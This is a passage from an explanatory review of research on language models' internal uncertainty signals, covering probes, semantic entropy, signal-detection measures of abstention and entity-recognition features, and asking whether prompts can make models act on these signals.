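# Can verbal instructions activate uncertainty signals that a language model represents but does not use?

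## What it would mean for an instruction to activate an uncertainty signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. It can produce a fluent answer even when it doesn't have a correct one. The obvious remedy is an abstention instruction, a line in the prompt that permits, requests or rewards the reply "I don't know". Whether the instruction works depends on what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

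The cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report that models answer such questions anyway, with replies like "cot(−540°) = 0". They recorded the models' internal activity before the first word of the reply and found that a very simple classifier could use it to separate impossible questions in mathematics and programming from matched questions that do have answers. This worked in all eleven models they tested, which had from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). So the models carried information that something was wrong with the question even though they answered it.

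Could the right words in the prompt have made a model act on that information? Testing this requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Looking inside a model

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, each layer computes an internal state for every position in the text, and the state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. This internal state, usually called a hidden state, is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of the 32 layers in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. A model generates its next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, so anything that affects the reply has to reach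 that state.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, then add up the results and a constant *b* to get a score, *w·h + b*. The researcher collects hidden states for several hundred questions, labels each question (for example, by whether the model answered it correctly), fits the weights, and tests the probe on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain an internal uncertainty signal, which is information that separates questions the model can answer from those it cannot. Researchers can also estimate uncertainty from the model's outputs. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings.

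The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Du and Hu's classifier averaged 0.939, but impossible arithmetic is an easy case. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about company filings and sampled eight further answers to each question. On the harder of two question sets, 15 to 23% of the answers were wrong even where all eight agreed with the original answer. Probes detected these confident errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best score based on the model's output. The right baseline is not always 0.5, however. In a pilot, Wang trained the same probe on a copy of one model with random weights, and it still reached about 0.63 from surface features of the text, so a probe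 at 0.7 has found only a weak signal.

A good probe shows that a model's hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states and observing what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) built such a vector for Google's Gemma 3 27B by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 low-confidence questions from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain from answering. Steering from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, so coverage, the share of questions the model answers, rose from 33.5% to 93%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

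### Three links between signal and words

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a two-stage process in which a model forms a degree of confidence, then compares it with a threshold. They mean this as a description of what the system computes and don't claim that any part of the network is a threshold. With the reply included, the process has three parts: a signal in the hidden states, a decision policy that turns confidence into a choice to answer or abstain, and the words the model produces. The policy may use the signal fully, a little, or not at all.

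The chain can break at any link. Du and Hu call a missing signal an encoding failure and an unused one a routing failure, and they argue that the cotangent case is a routing failure. As evidence, they compared the direction that marks impossible questions with the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087. This makes it unlikely that the models handle impossible questions through their trained refusal machinery, though Du and Hu acknowledge that the signal could lead to abstention by some other route. The wording of a reply should be treated as a separate link, because some replies indicated that a question was invalid, but almost none used a phrase like "I cannot" or "I do not know". An evaluator who searched only for those phrases would have missed them.

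Suppose a user adds "say you don't know if you are unsure". The instruction is part of the model's input, so it can change the hidden states at every later position. It might strengthen the signal, so that a probe separates the questions better than before. It might instead leave the signal unchanged but make it influence the decision to abstain more. Abstention would then become more selective, meaning more concentrated on the questions the model would get wrong. This second effect is the natural sense of "activating" a signal that the model represents but does not use. It is a case of elicitation, which means getting a model to show knowledge or ability that it has but does not display by default. A third possibility is that the instruction only makes the model more likely to abstain, on easy and hard questions alike.

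A change in behaviour does not distinguish between these possibilities. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave models a paragraph and a question that the paragraph did not always answer. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a hint that the question might be unanswerable raised the F1 score for spotting such questions from 37.3 to 91.5. (F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model catches with the share of its abstentions that are right; 100 is perfect.) A linear probe on the final layer scored 89.9 without the hint and 89.4 with it, so the hint did not strengthen the signal, at least not the part that a linear probe can read. But because F1 combines the two shares, a large gain could come from either better use of the signal or a lower threshold for abstaining.

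### Discrimination and readiness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates the two. Count a hit when the model abstains on a question it would have got wrong, and a false alarm when it abstains on one it would have got right. With *H* and *F* for the two rates, and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* are

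*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*.

The first number, d-prime, measures discrimination, which is how well abstention separates the questions the model cannot answer from those it can. The second is the decision criterion, and a high value means the model needs a lot of evidence before it abstains.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right (the known questions) and 40 wrong (the unknown ones) if it had to answer them all. By default it abstains on 8 of the unknown questions and 2 of the known ones. Its hit rate is 8/40 = 0.20 and its false-alarm rate is 2/60 = 0.033. These convert to z-scores of −0.84 and −1.83, so *d′* is 0.99 and *c* is 1.34. Two different abstention instructions then give the following results.

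| | Abstains on unknown (of 40) | Abstains on known (of 60) | d′ | c | Coverage | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 90% | 64% |
| Prompt A | 24 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 62% | 74% |
| Prompt B | 32 | 6 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 62% | 87% |

Both prompts produce 38 abstentions. An evaluator who counts how often the model says "I don't know" will rate them equal, yet only prompt B improved discrimination. Prompt A moved the criterion and nothing else. (With only 100 questions these are rough estimates, each *d′* having a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4.)

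Behaviour alone still cannot show how prompt B did this, so the researcher also needs a probe. To compare the probe with behaviour, the researcher can convert *d′* to AUROC. If the evidence for the two kinds of question follows bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a proportion. The default behaviour then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, and the behaviour under prompt B to about 0.93. If the probe scored 0.93 under both prompts, prompt B seems to have let more of the signal reach the decision. If the probe's score rose from 0.76 to 0.93, the prompt strengthened the signal itself. The equal-width assumption may well fail, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits curves of unequal width to language models for this reason. Without equal widths, a shift of criterion alone can change *d′* slightly, so small changes should be interpreted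 with caution.

Real prompts often look like prompt A. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering. The model never did this without the instruction. With it, the model challenged 74% of the questions that rested on a false assumption and 57% of the sound ones, a *d′* of about 0.47. Wagner's linear probe on the same model's hidden states separated the two kinds of question better, with an AUROC of 0.73, equivalent to a *d′* of about 0.87. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than Llama with the instruction, challenging 76% of the faulty questions and 78% of the sound ones.

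Refusals of harmful requests show a similar pattern. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the system prompts given to 13 models. In every model, the criterion was lower with prompts that favoured refusal than with prompts that favoured answering, averaging 0.30 and 0.55 respectively. The prompts had smaller effects on *d′*, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. These results are firmer for the ten open models than for the three commercial ones, which were each tested on at most 30 requests. Replacing the model can change *d′* more than rewording the prompt does. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, *d′* rose from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5.

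A shift of criterion can still be useful. In the table, prompt A raises accuracy on answered questions from 64% to 74%, because the model already abstained disproportionately on unknown questions and the prompt led to more abstentions of the same kind. It removes 16 wrong answers but also 12 right ones, which is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does more than three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. If *d′* had been zero, accuracy on answered questions would have been 60% however often the model abstained.

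Kumaran and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of their questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When they offered an abstention option and advised caution, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence, read from its output probabilities, was by far the best predictor of when it abstained, but its decisions followed that confidence only loosely. Assuming it would have got the same questions right and wrong as when it had to choose, GPT-4o abstained on about 63% of those it would have missed and 53% of those it would have got right, a *d′* of roughly 0.26. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong with an AUROC of 0.90, equivalent to a *d′* of about 1.8, which leaves considerable room for a better instruction to improve its abstentions.

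### Different ways of not knowing

The 40 unknown questions in the example could be unknown for different reasons. The model may never have learned the fact. For example, Kumaran and colleagues ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, which has a definite but obscure answer. The question may also be unanswerable, as when it asks for the cotangent of −540 degrees or a prediction of the future. Or the user may supply a passage that lacks the answer, as in Slobodkin and colleagues' experiments, where the right response is to decline even if the model could have answered from memory.

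A signal that detects one of these conditions can miss another. In five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, Wagner found that probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99). The same probes barely distinguished answerable questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The model's confidence in its own output did roughly the reverse. A probe that detects questions nobody can answer may therefore barely detect questions whose answers the model never learned.

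Overlooking this can make a gap between signal and behaviour hard to interpret. The LessWrong forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), while the model abstained on only 24.4% of them. By the post's counts, the model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%. Its abstentions therefore did not track answerability, and *d′* is slightly negative. But the answerable questions came from trivia collections, and some of those 641 were presumably about facts that Llama had never learned, in which case abstaining was correct. The 97.4% is also weaker evidence of an uncertainty signal than it appears, since Wagner found that a classifier that sees only the words of the question reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on the same collection.

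Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions in *Beyond “I Don’t Know”* and found that even the best struggled to tell an ambiguous question from one beyond their ability.

The kinds overlap somewhat. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi et al., 2026) found that directions learned from passages that lack the answer also pick out some questions that are subjective or lack a scientific consensus. Steering transfers less well. When Du and Hu pushed Mistral-7B towards treating a question as impossible, its replies to sound mathematics and programming questions changed 33 to 35 percentage points more often than under a random push of the same size. On questions about a passage, the same method had an effect of only 4 to 24 points across four models.

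## How probes and semantic entropy find uncertainty inside a model

Much of the research on these signals goes back to an Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The study used four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly in their raw form, before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. A model that can judge answers written by other people may also be able to judge its own.

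In their P(True) test, the model answers a question, then sees the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer" and has to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it puts on A. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, but did less to rank right answers above wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. Calibration was good on multiple-choice questions with concrete answers. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the option closest to "I don't know", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

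P(True) needs an answer to evaluate, but P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", needs only the question. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and labeled the question once per answer, so a question that the model got right 20 times appeared 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the hidden state at the question's last token. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also responded to kinds of input that were absent from its training, such as an article placed before the question. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it was 78% when a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall came first.

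After training on trivia alone, P(IK) scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on completing stories.

P(IK) provides weaker evidence than a probe does that a model already holds the signal. The researchers trained the whole model along with the new output, which may have created some of the information, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using the questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on questions only it got right and 0.41 on questions only the other got right. The difference is in the expected direction, but its small size suggests that much of P(IK) reflected general difficulty.

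### How widely the answers spread

A model that doesn't know an answer often responds differently each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes got one letter wrong. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary confabulations.

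Semantic entropy measures the arbitrariness. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, set out the method in three steps: sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in one group if each entails the other, which a second language model judges. "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as the same answer. With *p* for the share of the answers in each group, the simplest version of the formula is

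*H = −Σ p log p*.

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The three terms are −0.6 log 0.6 = 0.31, −0.3 log 0.3 = 0.36 and −0.1 log 0.1 = 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed.

The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model gave "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method counted two meanings and marked a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

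Across 30 combinations of task and model, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True) reached 0.698, and a probe on the final hidden state reached 0.687. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, matched the original method's detection with 59% of the samples by using a better statistical estimate of the entropy. Both versions measure how much the answers vary, but don't show whether the hidden states represent this variation before the answer begins.

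### Predicting the spread from one hidden state

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether the semantic entropy of a model's answers to a question is high or low. For each question, they had the model write its most likely answer and stored the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and at the last token of the answer. To label the questions, they sampled ten more answers to each with more randomness, computed the semantic entropy, and split the questions into "high" and "low" at the cut-off that left the least variation within the two groups. Nobody has to check whether the answers are right, so almost any set of questions can serve as training data.

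In short-answer tests, probes at the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and they generally did better in later layers. Probes at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse, so even before the model writes its first word, its hidden states carry information about how much its answers would vary. When the models wrote full sentences, probes more often worked best in the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers are mostly devoted to predicting the next word. The five models had from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

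A probe could reach such scores by recognising types of question. On a biomedical dataset, the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very high even in the earliest layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that it was mostly detecting yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to vary. In a better test, they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. The questions were the same in both conditions, so their type cannot explain the drop.

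The researchers also trained accuracy probes, which use the same hidden states but learn from labels of right and wrong answers. On data like their training data, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well, with AUROC differing on average by less than 0.03 in either direction. On unfamiliar tasks, the entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations but don't test one against the other. One is that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on imperfect answer keys. The other is that an accuracy probe may learn which topics the model gets wrong in one dataset, which helps little on another. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still worked better than either kind of probe.

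### Where the correctness signal sits

Accuracy probes work much better when they read the token that contains the answer. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls this the exact answer token and compares it with other positions. For the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, respectively, the AUROCs for detecting errors were as follows:

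| Position of the probe | Trivia | Common-sense reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| End of the reply | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |

The uncertainty signal is fairly strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the answer. A model deciding whether to answer can use only the signal available before it answers. Unless it writes out its reasoning first, the strongest signal appears after that decision, when the model can only add a doubt or retract the answer. Comparing the best probe with a model's abstentions therefore overstates how much of the signal the model could have used.

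Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The question's difficulty is the same for all 30 answers, so the probe must have detected something about the individual answers.

Their probes did not generalize well, however. The researchers trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but a much simpler measure, based on the model's output values for the answer tokens, usually did as well or better on the new dataset without any training. The probes' scores are therefore weak evidence of a general signal for truth. The probes beat the simpler measure mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.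 Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task.

Even within factual questions, the signal may have more than one origin. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with questions such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?" Attention is the mechanism that lets the hidden state at one position draw on earlier ones. The researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question from every later position, then checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. They call the signal question-anchored in the cases where it changed and answer-anchored in those where it didn't. In the answer-anchored cases, the prediction barely changed even when they removed the question and ran only the answer through the model, so the probe must have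 been using something in the answer itself.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern better-known people and things than answer-anchored answers did. Luo and colleagues infer that a model draws on the question when it has the relevant knowledge and relies on patterns in its own output when it doesn't. But part of the difference in accuracy may come from how they sorted the cases. Cutting an answer off from its question should make it look wrong to the probe, so most changes of verdict would come from answers the probe had first judged right. Another of their tests avoids this problem by using only correct answers. When the researchers replaced a question's key words with those of a different question, the probe's verdict changed far more often in the question-anchored cases. This result supports the distinction between the two pathways, but it doesn't show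 that the pathway depends on what the model knows.

If the link holds, a model would have trouble abstaining on obscure facts, where it most needs to, because the signal would depend on an answer it hasn't written yet. Luo and colleagues did not test this directly, since they probed the answer rather than the end of the question.

### How far answerability directions transfer

Other methods detect whether a question has an answer at all. Lavi et al. built a vector for this from pairs of passages and questions. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at each layer and at each of the few tokens between the user's message and the reply. They then added each resulting vector to the hidden states of Llama 3 8B or Gemma 3 12B and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with the word "unanswerable". To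 score a new question, they measured how far its hidden state pointed along that vector.

The direction identified 82 to 84% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it came from, slightly fewer than the 86 to 87% that an ordinary trained classifier identified. On other datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, and the direction's by only 7.4%. Choosing the direction by its effect on behaviour may have filtered out features specific to individual datasets. Macro-averaged F1, which averages the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, showed a similar pattern. Once the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each new dataset, the direction's F1 came within 2.6% of that of a direction built on that dataset. The ranking of questions transferred better than the cut-off did, and a model needs both to decide whether to answer.

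Pushing hidden states along the direction is a blunt way to control abstention. At the strongest setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, a *d′* of roughly 0.2. The push lowered the criterion so far that the models barely distinguished the two kinds of question. Every prompt in these steering tests told the model to say when a question was unanswerable, so the tests don't show what effect steering has without that instruction.

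Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (October 2026) tested transfer more widely in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They used six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems with a missing quantity, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions whose answer nobody knows. They also built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time, and used probes on four of the models to detect whether the user had revealed enough.

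| Training data → test data | AUROC, range across models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average) | 0.94–0.98 |
| Maths → other maths | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages → other passages | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer → maths | 0.46–0.57 |
| Single questions → conversations (middle and late layers) | 0.20–0.55 in three of four models |
| Conversations → other conversations | 0.93–0.94 |

The probes transferred well wherever the answer was missing for the same reason. The fourth row is weak evidence that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the question leaves something out". Its dataset includes questions like "Did we invent math or discover it?" and takes its answerable questions from other sources, so a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.94. After the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer to maths rose above 0.65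 in three of the six models. They consider it unresolved whether models represent the two separately.

Conversations are a harder test than single questions and closer to how people use chatbots. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the messages backwards. Probes trained on single questions typically indicated one or two messages too early that the user had said enough. Training on conversations raised the AUROC above 0.9, but much of that was because later messages are more likely to complete the request. Among messages at the same point in the conversation, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86, and a word-counting classifier did about as well. So it is unclear whether the hidden states contain any information about a conversation's completeness beyond what is plain from the user's words.

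### When the signals disagree

Semantic entropy and its probes measure how much a model's answers vary. P(True), P(IK) and accuracy probes estimate the chance that an answer is right, and answerability directions indicate whether a question has an answer. These properties are often correlated, since a model that lacks relevant information tends to guess differently each time, but they can diverge. For example, Kadavath and colleagues mention asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, yet its semantic entropy would be close to the maximum. A model that always gave 0 as the cotangent of −540 degrees would have a semantic entropy of zero, even though the question has no answer.

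Errors that a model makes consistently are the most serious problem for semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method isn't suited to them. Such errors are common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On it, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The study sampled only five answers per question, with less randomness than Kossen and colleagues used, which tends to make answers agree. But *HACK* (2025) found confident errors in Mistral models even with as much randomness as Kossen and colleagues used, and somewhat more of them with less, so reduced randomness adds to the problem but doesn't cause it.

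It is less clear how well hidden states reveal these errors. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers to each and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Wang's probes for errors on which all the samples agreed scored only a little higher, at 0.68 to 0.77. A model that abstained whenever its answers would vary would therefore still confidently give the wrong answers it produces consistently. An instruction to catch these errors would have to make the model use its signal of correctness, which seems to be much weaker in these cases.

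## How models recognise entities, and whether they use that recognition to abstain

Many factual questions are about a named entity, such as a film or a basketball player. If a model has no information about the entity, it can't answer the question, and the name alone is often enough to show this. Name recognition is therefore one of the simpler uncertainty signals to study, and researchers have partly traced how it affects a model's decision to abstain.

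Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state *x* as a sum of directions from a very large stock, with only a few in use at a time:

*x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b*.

A feature is a direction *d* paired with an activation *a*, which is zero unless the feature's input passes a learned threshold. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number of active features, so the autoencoder has to find directions that give a close approximation with only a few features active. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

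### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels are rough, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity that was not in its training data. Each label also covers every fact about an entity, so a model may be unable to answer some questions about a "known" film.

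The researchers then read the hidden state at the last token of each name. They gave each feature a separation score, which is the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find features that work for all four types of entity, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random text. They ranked features for known entities the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

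The features that best separated known from unknown entities were active almost only on one of the two groups. The top unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top known-entity feature on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model and then levelled off. Features that separated the groups for every type of entity were also concentrated in the middle layers.

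These autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. To test whether the features affected abstention, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version by adding a feature's direction to the hidden states from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. Without steering, the 2-billion-parameter model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the abstention rate to nearly 100%, and could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly. In one example, it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom the model declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

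In a further test, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write anything along the unknown-entity direction. Abstention fell sharply.

Steering also changed how the model looked up facts. A model's attention is split among units called heads, some of which, in the later layers, copy an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to the name, even when it was known, and adding the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. Recognition may therefore help control whether a model retrieves facts at all, which is a separate use of the signal from abstention.

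Steering only slightly changed what Gemma reported about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict mistakes, using only questions that the model answered rather than declined. In an older Gemma chat model, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the answer began. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The model therefore gave every wrong answer in this test despite whatever the feature indicated.

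### Abstention as the default

Anthropic researchers proposed a mechanism for a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They used a tool related to sparse autoencoders to trace which features contributed to a given word in the reply. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same name as plain text to continue, without the conversation format, it answered "Pickleball".

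In the conversation, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. These features received input from others that are active whenever a user is talking to the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. When Michael Jordan replaced Michael Batkin in the prompt, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". On this account, a model abstains when recognition does not suppress its default, and a separate signal of ignorance has only a secondary role.

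The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, and suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

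The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. For a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. For Karpathy, several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised his name and treated this as a sign that it could answer correctly.

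This error differs from ignoring a signal, because the model did act on its recognition of the name. But recognising a name is a poor guide to whether the model can list the person's papers. An instruction that made the model rely more on recognition would not prevent this error and could make it more common. A rule of abstaining on unfamiliar names also makes a model decline more often on rarely mentioned entities, as *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) notes, though the model may know the relevant fact about some of them.

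### From steering to use

Steering shows that changing a model's hidden states can change its behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on the steered feature, because a large enough change may trigger computations that ordinary text never does. The same doubt applies to steering with other signals, including the confidence vector of Kumaran and colleagues. Che and Li (2026) examined this doubt in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* for the two entity features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

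They first confirmed the original results. On 800 entities, the known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 132 to 316 of 400 questions about unknown entities. (Matching set phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, would have put the second figure at 369, because it counted some substantive answers as abstentions.)

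But this steering raised the feature's value to about 118. Without steering, its median on 400 such questions was 4.8 and its maximum was 31.7. On those questions, Che and Li set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name only. A value of 15.5, which is high but within the natural range, increased abstentions from 148 to 154, a difference that could easily be chance. A value of 118 increased them to 196, a rise of 12 percentage points. The original steering produced a rise of 46 points. It brought the feature to a similar value at the name but also steered every later token of the prompt. Much of the original effect therefore seems to depend on steering those later tokens, as well as on how far the feature was raised.

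To measure use, Che and Li paired each question about an unknown entity, *c₁*, with a similar question about a known one, *c₀*. Let *Z₁* and *Z₀* be the feature's natural values on the two questions, and let *Y(c, z)* be the abstention rate on questions *c* when the researchers set the feature to *z*. The natural difference in abstention is *Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)*. Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known one, and removal does the reverse. Each is scored as a fraction of the natural difference:

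*installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ*

*removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ*.

For downstream rescue, the researchers make a change at an earlier layer that alters both the feature and the behaviour. They then leave that change in place and restore the feature to its natural value at the later layer. With *Y(U)* for the abstention rate after the early change and *Y(U+R)* for the rate after restoration,

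*rescue = [Y(U+R) − Y(U)] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U)]*.

Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour. Removal and rescue test whether the model depends on the feature. Che and Li take the larger of these two measurements as the strength of use, because either one can miss a real dependence.

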